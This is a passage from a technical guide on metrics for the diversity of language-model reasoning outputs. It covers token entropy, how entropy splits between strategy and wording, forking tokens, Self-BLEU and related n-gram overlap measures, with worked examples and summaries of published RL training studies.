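2. Feed the prompt and each output back through the model. One pass returns a raw score, called a logit, for every vocabulary token at every position.
3. Divide the logits by the temperature T, convert them to probabilities with the softmax function (exponentiate, then divide by the total), and compute H_t at each position of the output, including the one where the output ends.
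4. Average over positions, then over outputs, then over prompts.

Software that records the full distribution while sampling can skip step 2.

Step 3 includes the temperature, so the same model has a different entropy at each setting. The 60-30-10 distribution has an entropy of 0.90 nats at T = 1, 0.69 at T = 0.6, and 0.55 at T = 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. Entropy computed at T = 1 describes the model, while entropy computed at the actual sampling settings describes the process that produced the outputs. Either choice is defensible if the researcher states it. Even entropy computed at T = 1 depends partly on the sampling temperature, because that temperature changes which texts the model writes and therefore which positions enter the average.

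Average token entropy is typically small. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* covers over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote at temperature 1.0 on AIME problems. A fifth of them had entropies above 0.672, so the average was at least 0.13. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and interprets the fall as a sign that the agent stopped exploring. Whether a fall of that size reflects a change in strategies depends on where in the text the entropy was.

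### Sums, averages and length

Summing H_t over a whole output favours long outputs. At 0.3 nats per token, the sum is 150 nats for 500 tokens and 300 for 1,000, even if the longer text only explains each step twice. Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) call this length bias in *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* and divide the sum by the number of tokens to remove it.

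Dividing by the number of tokens creates a different problem, because predictable text lowers the average. Suppose a model learns to follow its 500-token solution with 500 tokens of nearly fixed text, such as a restatement of the problem and a formatted summary. The sum stays near 150 nats, but the average falls from 0.3 to 0.15 nats per token, even though the solutions are as varied as before.

Mean token entropy also depends on whether you average within each output first or pool the tokens from all outputs. If one output has 100 tokens averaging 0.5 nats and another has 900 tokens averaging 0.2, the mean of the two averages is 0.35, while the mean over all 1,000 tokens is 0.23. Pooling gives more weight to long outputs, which are often those in which the model got stuck.

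A plain average also hides how uneven the values are. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, sorted 45.9 million tokens from three reasoning models by entropy and found that the lowest 60 percent added almost nothing to the total. Most of the entropy came from a small number of transition words such as "wait" and "but". They use average entropy as a "soft count" of such words, and stop a model's reasoning when the recent average rises far enough above the average for the whole trace. If they are right, a model that reconsiders its reasoning more often will have higher token entropy, and could be mistaken for a more diverse one.

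In *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of combining token entropies to tell good solutions from poor ones, using 512 solutions per AIME 2025 problem from Qwen3-14B. The average over all tokens failed, as did the average over the 0.5 percent of tokens with the highest entropy. The sum over that top 0.5 percent worked best, partly because longer solutions have more tokens in their top 0.5 percent. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on a fifth of a data set, its average score on mathematics benchmarks was 31.3 with examples chosen by this sum, 29.1 with the longest examples and 23.9 with random examples. Choosing by length alone thus gave about 70 percent of the sum's improvement over random choice.

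Averaging entropy within each reasoning step keeps some of the detail that an overall average loses. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025) splits traces at blank lines and plots the average entropy of successive steps. On AIME 2025, entropy in correct traces fluctuated early and then fell towards zero, while in incorrect traces it stayed flat with occasional spikes. The overall average predicted correctness poorly. Picking the trace with the lowest average entropy out of five raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 40 to 48 percent, but lowered that of Qwen3-8B from 67 to 60 percent.

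### When only the top few probabilities are available

Many commercial interfaces return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens at each position. The missing probabilities hardly affect the entropy where one token has 99.9 percent of the probability, but they matter at uncertain positions, which contribute most of the total entropy.

Suppose the interface returns five tokens whose probabilities add up to 98 percent, from a vocabulary of 150,000. The missing 2 percent adds to the entropy between 0.08 nats, if a single token holds all of it, and 0.32 nats, if it is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Reporting both bounds is accurate but gives a wide range. Rescaling the five probabilities to sum to one gives a single number that is always too low.

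If the interface returns the probability of each sampled token, a researcher can estimate the summed entropy without the rest of the distribution. A distribution's entropy is by definition the average of −ln p_t over draws from it. In the 60-30-10 example, −ln p_t is 0.51, 1.20 or 2.30, and weighting these values by their probabilities gives 0.90 again. The researcher can therefore add −ln p_t along each sampled output and average the sums over outputs. This estimate is noisier than the full calculation, so it needs enough outputs to average out the noise.

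The returned probabilities must also be computed at the temperature used for sampling. If the software samples the 60-30-10 example at T = 0.6 but reports probabilities for T = 1, the average is 0.74, which is not the entropy at either temperature.

### How much of the entropy is about strategy

Since an output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, its negative logarithm is a sum with one term per token. Averaged over what the model might draw at position t, given the text so far, that position's term equals H_t. Write Y for the whole output. Averaging over all outputs then gives the chain rule:

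H(Y) = the expected value of H_1 + H_2 + … + H_T, where T is the output's length.

Summing the token entropies H_t over one sampled output gives an unbiased estimate of H(Y), the entropy of the model's distribution over complete outputs. This holds only if H_t is computed with the same temperature and top-p used for sampling.

Now suppose a rule assigns every output a strategy S. The text determines the label, so knowing both Y and S is the same as knowing Y, and H(Y, S) = H(Y). The chain rule also lets us learn the strategy first and the text second, which gives H(Y, S) = H(S) + H(Y | S). Hence

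H(Y) = H(S) + H(Y | S).

H(S) is the uncertainty about which strategy the model will use. H(Y | S) is the uncertainty left in the text once the strategy is known, including its wording, notation, layout and level of detail. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) apply this identity to correct solutions. They add that if the labeller sometimes gives the same text different labels, H(S | Y) must be subtracted from the right-hand side.

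A choice among four equally likely strategies has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A 500-token output at 0.3 nats per token has a total entropy of 150 nats, so the choice of strategy accounts for 0.9 percent of it. With a thousand equally likely strategies, the choice would still account for less than 5 percent. The table shows how much different choices contribute to the entropy of such an output.

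| Source of uncertainty | Nats in total | Contribution to the average per token |
|---|---|---|
| One even choice between two strategies | 0.69 | 0.0014 |
| Four equally likely strategies | 1.39 | 0.0028 |
| Fifty even choices between two synonyms | 34.7 | 0.069 |
| Everything | 150 | 0.300 |

If training removed three of the four strategies and changed nothing else, average token entropy would fall from 0.300 to 0.297, a change too small to notice on a training chart. Removing the fifty synonym choices would lower it to 0.231 and could look like collapse. The search agent's fall from 0.188 to 0.070 would amount to 59 nats over 500 tokens, about forty times the entropy of a choice among four strategies, so nearly all of the fall in an output of that length would have to come from something other than strategy.

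Token entropy and the variety of strategies can still fall together, because the same training may narrow both. *Search-E1* (2026) reports this in a small model that answers questions by issuing search queries. Over 40 training steps, token entropy fell from 86 to 69 percent of its starting value. The number of distinct trajectories among five samples fell from 3.84 to 3.02, and the number of distinct opening queries from 3.28 to 2.44. In that run, the drop in entropy correctly indicated a loss of variety. The relationship may not hold for another model or task because, as the arithmetic above shows, the variety of trajectories did not account for most of the token entropy.

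### Forking tokens

Even if strategy accounts for so little of the total entropy, it might be concentrated in a few identifiable places. Wang, Yu and colleagues looked for them in their million tokens from Qwen3-8B. About half of the tokens had entropy below 0.01 nats, and the top 20 percent were above 0.672. Among tokens that occurred more than 100 times, many of those with the highest average entropy were connectives such as "however", "thus" and "because", or words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "given". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. The researchers call the high-entropy minority forking tokens, because the text could branch there.

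To test whether the forks matter, they sampled with one temperature at positions with entropy above 0.672 and another everywhere else. Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks worked far better than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense. Most forks also remained after training. After RLVR on a 14-billion-parameter model, 87 percent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were also in the top fifth for the base model, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

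The temperature test shows that randomness at these positions affects accuracy, but not that the branches are different strategies. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, just above the threshold of 0.672, so an even choice between "thus" and "so" would qualify, as would one between algebra and geometry.

*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) tests this more directly by starting new branches at selected points in a reasoning trace. It splits the resulting tree into blocks of text between branch points and uses embeddings to compare blocks that start at the same point. Branching at the highest-entropy tokens produced the most varied neighbouring blocks, but the variety was limited to a short stretch of the path, and few branches reached a correct answer. A sentence-level entropy rule led to more correct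 answers. High token entropy therefore marks where the next few words will differ, but not necessarily where the solution will.

### Before the first calculation

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, located the loss of diversity more precisely by using Countdown, a puzzle whose solutions a program can list in full. The player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their entrance, the first number and operator, so these two share the entrance "4 ×". For each model they measured coverage, the share of all valid solutions that appear in 320 samples.

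As Qwen2.5-3B trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5 to 29 percent between steps 50 and 275, while its coverage fell from 34 to 11 percent. In 1,530 correct solutions written by a program, the tokens up to the first operator lost an average of 4.50 nats of log-probability each between steps 25 and 275, meaning their probability fell about 90-fold. Later tokens lost an average of 0.28 nats each, a fall in probability of about a quarter. The ratio between the two losses is 16 to 1, and it was 11 to 1 in a separate GRPO run.

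The trained model could still carry out solutions that it no longer started on its own. When Zhou and Li supplied an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", the share of attempts that reached a valid solution with the intended entrance rose from 1.8 to 21.2 percent. They also tested 28 entrances that the step-50 model had used but the step-275 model never used in 320 samples. Given the opening, the step-275 model completed 53 percent of its attempts, a similar share to the step-50 model's 48 percent.

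No program can list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so for these problems they drew 64 outputs each, extracted the first complete calculation from each output, and applied the frequency formula to those calculations. Across six benchmarks, the entropy of the first calculations fell from 1.06 to 0.74 nats (30 percent) after RLVR in a 7-billion-parameter model, and by 41 percent in a 14-billion-parameter one. On a word problem about baking cookies, 10 of the base model's 59 correct outputs worked backwards from the final number. None of the trained model's 64 outputs did, and 53 of them set up the same forward equation.

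Average token entropy would barely change, because a loss of 0.32 nats spread over a 500-token output lowers the average by only 0.0006 nats. First-calculation entropy works better because it measures one meaningful choice per output and leaves out the hundreds of small ones that follow.

It still doesn't count strategies, because two solutions may add the same numbers first and then diverge, or do the same sums in a different order. Later steps also matter more in ordinary problems than in Countdown. When Zhou and Li supplied first calculations that only the base model had found, the trained model reached a correct solution in 85 percent of attempts on GSM8K and 71 percent on MATH500, a set of competition problems.

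Not every model's outputs narrowed. In Olmo 3, first-calculation entropy was 1.19 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.27 after preference training and 1.14 after RLVR, while accuracy rose at each stage. This is compatible with the large loss of diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found in Olmo 3 at supervised fine-tuning, because Zhou and Li's comparison starts after that stage. The two studies also scored different text.

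Training may narrow only how a model phrases its next step. Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *BODHI* on 235 AIME questions. They collected about 20,000 solutions from leading models, split them into steps, and had an LLM judge merge steps with the same meaning, forming a tree for each question. At a branching point, they could then offer a model two continuations and convert its average log-probability for each into a preference between them. The entropy of this preference is 0.69 when it is even and falls as the model favors either continuation more strongly.

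Compared with models trained only to imitate reasoning traces, RLVR-trained models had lower entropy between continuations with different meanings in all four model families. In three of the four, this entropy fell more than the entropy between rewordings. These scores measure preferences among steps that the researchers supplied, so the researchers also sampled 128 continuations from the models at each of 200 points and grouped them by meaning. Adding RLVR reduced the entropy over groups by 0.17 nats in Qwen3-8B and by 0.43 in Gemma 3 12B. The models' next steps therefore varied less in content, although a different next step is not always a different strategy.

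### Right and wrong outputs

Part of any fall in entropy comes from the model making fewer mistakes. Yu and colleagues separate this from a loss of variety among correct answers. Let p be the probability that an output is right and R its result, right or wrong. The text determines the result, so the chain rule applies as it did for strategy:

H(Y) = H(R) + p H(Y | right) + (1 − p) H(Y | wrong).

H(R) is never more than 0.69 nats, so nearly all of the entropy lies within the groups of right and wrong outputs. Average token entropy is p times the average for right outputs plus (1 − p) times the average for wrong ones, where p is the accuracy. Suppose right outputs average 0.25 nats per token and wrong ones 0.40. If accuracy rises from 50 to 90 percent and neither average changes, the overall average falls 18 percent, from 0.325 to 0.265, without either group narrowing.

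Wrong outputs tend to have higher entropy. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of two sizes with six RLVR algorithms and compared right and wrong outputs to the same questions. They used the 40 to 57 questions per model that had at least eight of each. Token entropy was higher for wrong outputs in all 12 comparisons, and the confidence interval excluded equality in 10. However, overall entropy was a poor predictor of accuracy. One algorithm, GTPO, reduced entropy to nearly zero early in training, yet the larger model trained with it solved 71.0 percent of MATH500, compared with 71.8 percent for ordinary GRPO.

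To measure strategies separately, they grouped correct and logically valid solutions by their central idea and took the exponential of the entropy over groups as the effective number of strategies. They divided this by the base model's number to get a retention rate. Every algorithm reduced the number of strategies, with retention ranging from 84 to almost 100 percent. GTPO had the lowest retention at both sizes.

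Retention rates this high do not necessarily show that diversity was preserved, because an effective number of strategies cannot fall below 1. If the base model had an effective 1.2 strategies on a problem, a model that always used the same one would still retain 83 percent. The GTPO figures could therefore mean a small loss of diversity or a total one, depending on how many strategies the base model had. The study also used only one model family and a single training run per setting.

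Fu and colleagues take a different route and leave wrong outputs out of the sum. Their effective entropy is

H_eff = −Σ π(y) ln π(y), taken over correct outputs y only,

where π(y) is the model's probability of writing y. To estimate it from a sample set, give each correct output the value −ln π(y), give each wrong one 0, and average over all N outputs.

Because the probabilities of the correct outputs don't sum to one, the result depends on how often the model is right. With p as the probability of a correct output and H(Y | right) as the entropy among correct outputs, Fu and colleagues show that

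H_eff = p H(Y | right) − p ln p.

If the entropy among correct outputs is 150 nats, effective entropy is 75.3 at 50 percent accuracy and 135.1 at 90 percent, a rise of 79 percent with no increase in the variety of correct outputs. If the entropy among correct outputs fell by a third, to 100 nats, over the same gain in accuracy, effective entropy would still rise to 90.1. Rearranging the formula gives H(Y | right) = H_eff / p + ln p, which removes the dependence on accuracy. Comparisons of models with different accuracies should report this quantity, though it still grows with length and mostly reflects differences in wording. Fu and colleagues accept that effective entropy does not measure strategy diversity, which they assess separately. They introduced it as a training bonus, where its dependence on accuracy does less harm because training is also meant to make outputs correct.

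Errors by the program that checks the answers also distort the estimate. If the checker accepts 5 percent of wrong outputs, the estimate includes 5 percent of the entropy of those outputs. This distortion matters most when the model is usually wrong.

### Entropy over strategic phrases

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that average token entropy mostly reflects routine text, such as arithmetic and formatting, which becomes predictable as a model gets better at it. They prefer to measure the variety of "strategic grams", which are automatically identified phrases that steer a solution, such as "let's try a different approach" or "we can use the fact that".

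1. Extract every run of three to five tokens from a large collection of successful solutions.
2. Embed these n-grams and cluster them, so that different phrasings of the same move end up together.
3. For each cluster, count the solutions that contain at least one of its n-grams.
4. Keep the 20 percent of clusters that appear in the most solutions.

Wang, Xu and colleagues then apply the frequency formula to the strategic phrases in a model's outputs. During reinforcement learning, the entropy of these phrases rose steadily in Qwen models, but in a Llama model it fell before rising. Token entropy on the routine text dropped sharply early in training. Randomly deleting 30 percent of the phrases changed the curves little. The researchers conclude that falling token entropy does not necessarily mean a loss of exploration.

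That conclusion agrees with the chain-rule arithmetic, but the phrase measure has weaknesses. "Let's try a different approach" doesn't specify the new approach, and a model can write it and then repeat the same method. The formula also pools phrases across outputs, so eight identical traces that each use many different phrases score as high as one such trace, just as eight copies of A2 scored 2.30. Trace length may also inflate the trend. Entropy estimated from a small number of phrases tends to be too low, and the models' traces grew longer as phrase entropy rose, so each output supplied more phrases to count. Comparing equal numbers of phrases at each stage of training would remove that effect.

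Phrase entropy and the effective number of strategies can therefore move in opposite directions. For example, a model may learn to plan, check and backtrack in more ways within each solution while its correct solutions to any one problem increasingly share the same central idea.

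## Self-BLEU and n-gram overlap

Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences each output shares with the rest of its sample set, so a researcher can check a value by hand and list the phrases that produced it. It needs only the text, whereas token entropy requires the model's probabilities and average cosine similarity requires an encoder. Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002 to grade machine translations against human ones.

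### How BLEU works

BLEU compares one text, the hypothesis, with one or more reference texts. It starts from n-gram precision, the share of the hypothesis's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Without a limit on repeated matches, the hypothesis "the the the the" would have a unigram precision of 1 against almost any English reference, since almost all of them contain "the". BLEU therefore clips the count, so an n-gram can match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains "the" twice, only two of the four count as matches and the unigram precision is 2/4. With several references, the limit is the highest count in any single reference.

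BLEU computes this precision for single words, word pairs and so on up to n-grams of length K, then takes the geometric mean (the K-th root of their product). Longer n-grams capture word order, since a scrambled sentence keeps its single words but loses most of its pairs. If the precision is zero at any length, the score is zero.

Precision alone would favour very short hypotheses, which have few chances to be wrong. The brevity penalty corrects for this. If the hypothesis has c tokens and the reference has r, the penalty BP is 1 when c is at least r, and exp(1 − r/c) when the hypothesis is shorter. With p_n as the clipped precision for n-grams,

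BLEU = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_K)^(1/K).

We can score A1 ("sum the list by pairing the ends to get 55") as the hypothesis against B ("sum the list by applying the formula to get 55") as the reference, with K = 2. Eight of A1's ten words occur in B, all except "pairing" and "ends". Five of A1's nine word pairs occur in B ("sum the", "the list", "list by", "to get" and "get 55"). The texts are equally long, so the brevity penalty is 1, and the score is the square root of 0.8 × 0.556, or 0.667.

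### From BLEU to Self-BLEU

*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) proposed Self-BLEU for comparing text generators. Several of these were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network writes text and another tries to tell it from human text. GANs often collapse into producing a few very similar outputs. Ordinary BLEU against a collection of human sentences cannot detect this, because a generator that only repeats one sentence from the collection scores 100 percent (*Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries*, 2019).

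Self-BLEU replaces the human references with the generator's own outputs. Each output in turn is the hypothesis, all the others are its references, and the N scores are averaged:

Self-BLEU = (1/N) Σ BLEU(output i, all outputs except i).

A higher value means less diversity. For the three short answers, with K = 2 and no smoothing, the calculation goes as follows.

| Hypothesis | References | Matching words | Matching word pairs | BLEU |
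|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2 and B | 8 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 0.667 |
| A2 | A1 and B | 1 of 10 | 0 of 9 | 0 |
| B | A1 and A2 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 0.667 |

The Self-BLEU of the set is 1.333/3, or 0.444. A set of just A1 and A2, which use the same strategy, would have a Self-BLEU of 0, which indicates maximum diversity. A set of A1 and B, which use different strategies, would score 0.667.

Zhu and colleagues designed Self-BLEU for collections of text generated without a prompt. Their models learned from 10,000 image captions and wrote new ones, so two captions had no reason to describe the same scene. Solutions to one mathematics problem, however, all concern the same objects. The phrasing they share raises Self-BLEU and rewording lowers it, whether or not the solutions use the same strategy.

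### Settings that change the number

The highest order K, the length of the longest run of words counted, has the largest effect. For A1 against B, BLEU is 0.80 at K = 1, 0.67 at K = 2, 0.55 at K = 3 and 0.39 at K = 4. It is 0 at K = 5 because the two answers share no run of five words. Zhu and colleagues reported each order from 2 to 5 separately. These are four of their six generators, including a plain language model trained without an adversary.

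| Generator | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 0.916 | 0.769 | 0.583 | 0.408 |
| RankGAN | 0.959 | 0.882 | 0.762 | 0.618 |
| TextGAN | 0.942 | 0.931 | 0.804 | 0.746 |
| LeakGAN | 0.966 | 0.913 | 0.848 | 0.780 |

At K = 2 the four models' Self-BLEU scores lie within 0.05 of one another, since almost any large set of captions reuses the common word pairs. At K = 5 the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 0.37. RankGAN looks less diverse than TextGAN at K = 2 but more diverse at every higher K.

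Higher n-gram orders separated the caption generators better, but they don't necessarily work better for reasoning paths. Lee and colleagues tried orders 2, 3 and 4 in a related measure of distance between solutions, and order 2 agreed best with strategy labels.

Researchers also combine the n-gram orders differently. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao et al., 2025) describes its Self-BLEU scores as averaged over 1- to 4-grams. If this means the plain average of BLEU with K = 1, 2, 3 and 4, A1 scores 0.60 against B, compared with 0.39 under standard BLEU with K = 4.

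Smoothing keeps a score from being 0 when an n-gram order has no matches. Without it, A2 gets 0 although it shares a word with the others. One common method adds 1 to the matches and to the total at every order above the first, which raises A2's pair precision to 1/10 and its score to 0.10. Another replaces a zero match count with 0.1, which gives A2 a score of 0.03. The Self-BLEU of the three answers is 0.444 unsmoothed, 0.495 with the first method and 0.456 with the second. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses BLEU with K = 4 "with smoothing", which could mean either of these methods or several others. The choice of method can decide the result for one-line dialogue turns, but it matters little for solutions hundreds of tokens long, because nearly all of them share at least one run of four tokens with another solution.

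The tokenizer matters most in mathematics. Splitting at spaces makes "x^2+2x+1=0" and "x^2+2x=-1" two different tokens with no overlap. Splitting into symbols gives the second equation nine tokens, eight of which occur in the first. Splitting at spaces also leaves punctuation attached, so if A2 ended in "55." with a full stop, it would no longer share even the answer with A1. A language model's own tokenizer avoids that problem but can make different numbers match. Qwen's tokenizers split numbers into single digits, so 125 and 251 match completely at the level of single tokens.

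Output length affects BLEU through the brevity penalty and makes the score asymmetric. Suppose a fourth answer reads "sum the list to get 55". All six of its words and four of its five word pairs occur in A1, but it is four words shorter, so the penalty is 0.51 and its BLEU against A1 is 0.46. When A1 is scored against the short answer, there is no penalty, but A1 contains words that the short answer lacks, so its BLEU is 0.52. An average over pairs should therefore include both directions.

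When there are several references, BLEU takes r from the one closest in length to the hypothesis. A large sample set usually contains an output of similar length, so the brevity penalty has little effect. Length still affects the score because longer references contain more of the common phrases, giving every hypothesis more to match. If training makes a model's solutions longer, low-order Self-BLEU may rise for that reason alone. Length was probably not the main cause of the high scores in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where LeakGAN tended to write long sentences and TextGAN short ones, yet both scored above the other generators from K = 3 upwards.

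### Against all the others, or two at a time

Self-BLEU tends to rise with N, and the effect can be strong, so values are comparable only for equal N. If a model uses a phrase in 5 percent of its outputs, an output containing that phrase has a 30 percent chance of sharing it with at least one other output when N = 8, and an 80 percent chance when N = 32. In the word2vec study, which scored each of 1,000 sentences against the other 999, such a match was practically certain. The study notes that it was unclear how many sentences Zhu and colleagues had used, so the two sets of results have no common scale.

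(There is a rare exception to the rise. If a 10-token hypothesis has one 7-token reference, it gets no penalty. If an 11-token reference joins the set, that one is closer in length, and the penalty becomes 0.90.)

Kang and colleagues also call their pairwise average "Self-BLEU", and DIVER, a training method that rewards low overlap, scores pairs too. For the three short answers, the pairwise score is 0.667 for A1 and B and 0 for the two pairs that include A2. The average is 0.222, half the 0.444 from scoring each answer against the other two together.

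The two procedures can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose 16 outputs consist of eight texts that each appear twice, and no two different texts share any words. When each output is scored against all the others, it matches its duplicate and scores 1, so Self-BLEU is 1, as it would be for 16 copies of one text. But only eight of the 120 pairs of outputs are identical, so the pairwise average is 0.07. Here the pairwise average is closer to what a user would want to know, since the set contains eight different texts.

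The opposite case is an output whose first half comes from one output and whose second half comes from another. Its score against all the others is close to 1, which is correct because it contains almost nothing new. Its pairwise scores are much lower. For reasoning paths, the twin case is probably more common, because a model with a few habitual solutions produces each of them several times. Ordinary Self-BLEU then hardly depends on how many habitual solutions there are.

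Both procedures become slow for large collections. Nguyen (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, notes that the running time of Self-BLEU grows with the square of the number of texts. Thirty-two outputs require 992 comparisons, which run quickly, but 1,000 outputs require 999,000. Scoring each output against all the others is faster with a table that lists, for each n-gram, its highest and second-highest counts in any output and which output has the highest. The clipping limit for an output is then the highest count, or the second-highest if that output has the highest count itself. One pass through the texts builds the table and another scores them. The pairwise average has no equally simple shortcut, but a random sample of pairs estimates it well.

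A Self-BLEU value of 0.42 is hard to interpret without knowing the n-gram orders and how the researchers combined them, the smoothing, the tokenizer, N, and whether they scored each output against all the others or in pairs. A paper also needs to state whether a higher score means more or less diversity, because some reverse the scale. Lee and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report one minus Self-BLEU, so higher means more diverse, and Jin and colleagues plot negative Self-BLEU.

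### Other counts of shared text

Four simpler measures often appear beside Self-BLEU or in its place.

Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams across all outputs for a prompt, divided by the total number of n-grams. The three short answers contain 30 words, 20 of them different, so distinct-1 is 0.67. Of their 27 adjacent word pairs, 22 are different, so distinct-2 is 0.81. Chen and colleagues mainly report distinct-1, to measure how rich the vocabulary is. Jin and colleagues multiply the ratios for n = 1 to 5, which gives 0.45 here. Most of the reduction comes from n = 1 and n = 2, because longer sequences seldom repeat.

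Distinct-n falls as N grows, even more predictably than Self-BLEU rises. Eight copies of A2 have a distinct-1 of 0.125, and 32 copies have 0.031. It also falls as outputs get longer, since any long text reuses words such as "the". Distinct-n does not separate repetition between outputs from repetition within them. Nguyen describes a related measure, seq-rep-n, which is the share of repeated n-grams within a single text. Computing it for each output shows how much of a low distinct-n comes from repetition within outputs.

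The bigram Jaccard distance between two outputs is one minus the number of word pairs they share divided by the number that appear in either. A1 and B have nine pairs each and share five, so the distance is 1 − 5/13, or 0.62. Lee and colleagues tried different n-gram orders for this distance. It has no brevity penalty, gives the same value in both directions and requires no smoothing. For texts of equal length, it carries the same information as BLEU's pair precision p, since the shared fraction is p/(2 − p). For texts of different lengths, it is very sensitive to how much detail each one includes. If a 400-token solution repeats a 100-token solution word for word and adds explanation, the distance between them is 0.75.

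Self-ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that two texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. For A1 and B it is "sum the list by the to get 55", eight words. The score is the harmonic mean of the shares of each text that the subsequence covers, here 8/10 and 8/10, which gives 0.8. As with Self-BLEU, a lower value means more diversity. Because gaps are allowed, changing a few words in the middle of a phrase lowers the score less than it lowers BLEU, but reordering large blocks lowers it much more. If one solution handles two cases in paragraphs of 100 words each that share no words, and another has the same paragraphs in reverse order, the common subsequence covers only one paragraph and the score is 0.5. BLEU with K = 2 is above 0.99, because only the word pair where the paragraphs join has changed. Swapping two independent cases does not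 change the strategy, so BLEU is the better measure here.

The fourth measure uses only the equations in the outputs, dividing the number of different equations by the total. Lee and colleagues credit it to Wu and colleagues (2024). Suppose two solutions add the numbers from 1 to 10 by pairing, each writing "1 + 10 = 11" and "5 × 11 = 55", and two others use the formula and write only "10 × 11 / 2 = 55". Three of the six equations are different, so the ratio is 0.5. If the second pairing solution instead writes "10 + 1 = 11" and "11 × 5 = 55", the ratio rises to 0.83, although the strategies are the same. Putting equations into a standard form before comparing them would prevent this, but it is harder for longer rearrangements and for equations that differ only in how many steps a solution writes out. The measure also gives little information about arguments that use few equations, such as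 proofs by symmetry.

The first three measures and Self-BLEU agree about the short answers.

| Measure | A1 and B (different strategies) | A1 and A2 (same strategy) | All three | More diverse when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU, K = 2 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.444 | lower |
| Distinct-2 | 0.722 | 1 | 0.815 | higher |
| Bigram Jaccard distance | 0.615 | 1 | 0.872 | higher |
| Self-ROUGE-L | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.567 | lower |

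The last column of values uses the best-matching reference for Self-ROUGE-L and the average over pairs for the Jaccard distance. All four measures rate the pair whose outputs share a strategy as more diverse. Their agreement isn't evidence that they are right, because they all count the same shared words.

### Why garbled text looks diverse

Measures based on n-gram overlap rate nonsense as highly diverse because it shares almost no n-grams with other outputs. Even a few errors can greatly increase the measured diversity. Suppose two solutions are identical, and 10 percent of the words in each are replaced at random with words that appear nowhere else. A single word still matches if neither copy changed it, which happens 81 percent of the time. A run of four words matches only if all eight words across the two copies are unchanged, which happens 43 percent of the time. BLEU with K = 4 between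 the two copies falls from 1 to about 0.59, although neither copy contains a new idea. With many damaged copies as references, the score falls only to about 0.77, because most phrases survive intact in at least one of them.

Raising the sampling temperature often makes text incoherent before it makes the meaning much more varied. In *Intent Factored Generation*, Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue that a higher temperature varies both the intent of a response and its phrasing, and that phrasing accounts for most of the increase in diversity. Their alternative is to have the model first write a short statement of intent, such as a few keywords, at a high temperature, then write the response at a lower one. For Reddit comments, they plotted diversity against a separate coherence score. A diversity metric alone would not have distinguished more varied content from incoherent text.

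Scoring only correct outputs does not fully solve this, because a solution with stray words or a digression can still reach the right answer. When n-gram diversity rises along with a higher temperature or lower accuracy, the rise needs checking, and reading a dozen of the lowest-overlap outputs is often enough.

Low temperatures can also produce misleadingly good scores. Nguyen fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Harry Potter novels and always took the most probable next token. One continuation repeated the sentence "I'm not going to tell you what happened" until the text ended. If continuations of other prompts repeated other sentences, Self-BLEU across the collection would be close to zero. Even a reference that contained the same sentence once would barely raise the score, because clipping would count only one repetition. Seq-rep-n would detect the problem, since nearly all of the n-grams in such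 a text are repeats.

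## Where the three metrics agree and disagree

Papers on training methods often report several diversity metrics side by side. These metrics commonly agree, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because a single change in the outputs, such as more uniform wording, can move all of them at once. Disagreements are rarer, and most can be traced to the sampling or the text.

### Token entropy and n-gram diversity during training

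Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO four times, changing only the coefficient on token entropy in the training objective. Entropy collapsed with a coefficient of 0 and collapsed further with −0.001, which penalizes entropy. A coefficient of 0.001 reduced the collapse, and 0.002 made entropy rise in the later stages of training. At intervals during each run, they sampled answers to the AIME 2024 problems and computed n-gram diversity, the product of the distinct-n ratios for n from 1 to 5.

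They compared entropy with n-gram diversity using the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. It is 1 if the checkpoint with higher entropy always has higher n-gram diversity, −1 if the order always reverses, and near 0 if there is no pattern. The average over the four runs was 0.88. They also drew the same chart for Self-BLEU, with the sign flipped. They conclude that entropy and diversity are strongly related, but they report a coefficient only for n-gram diversity.

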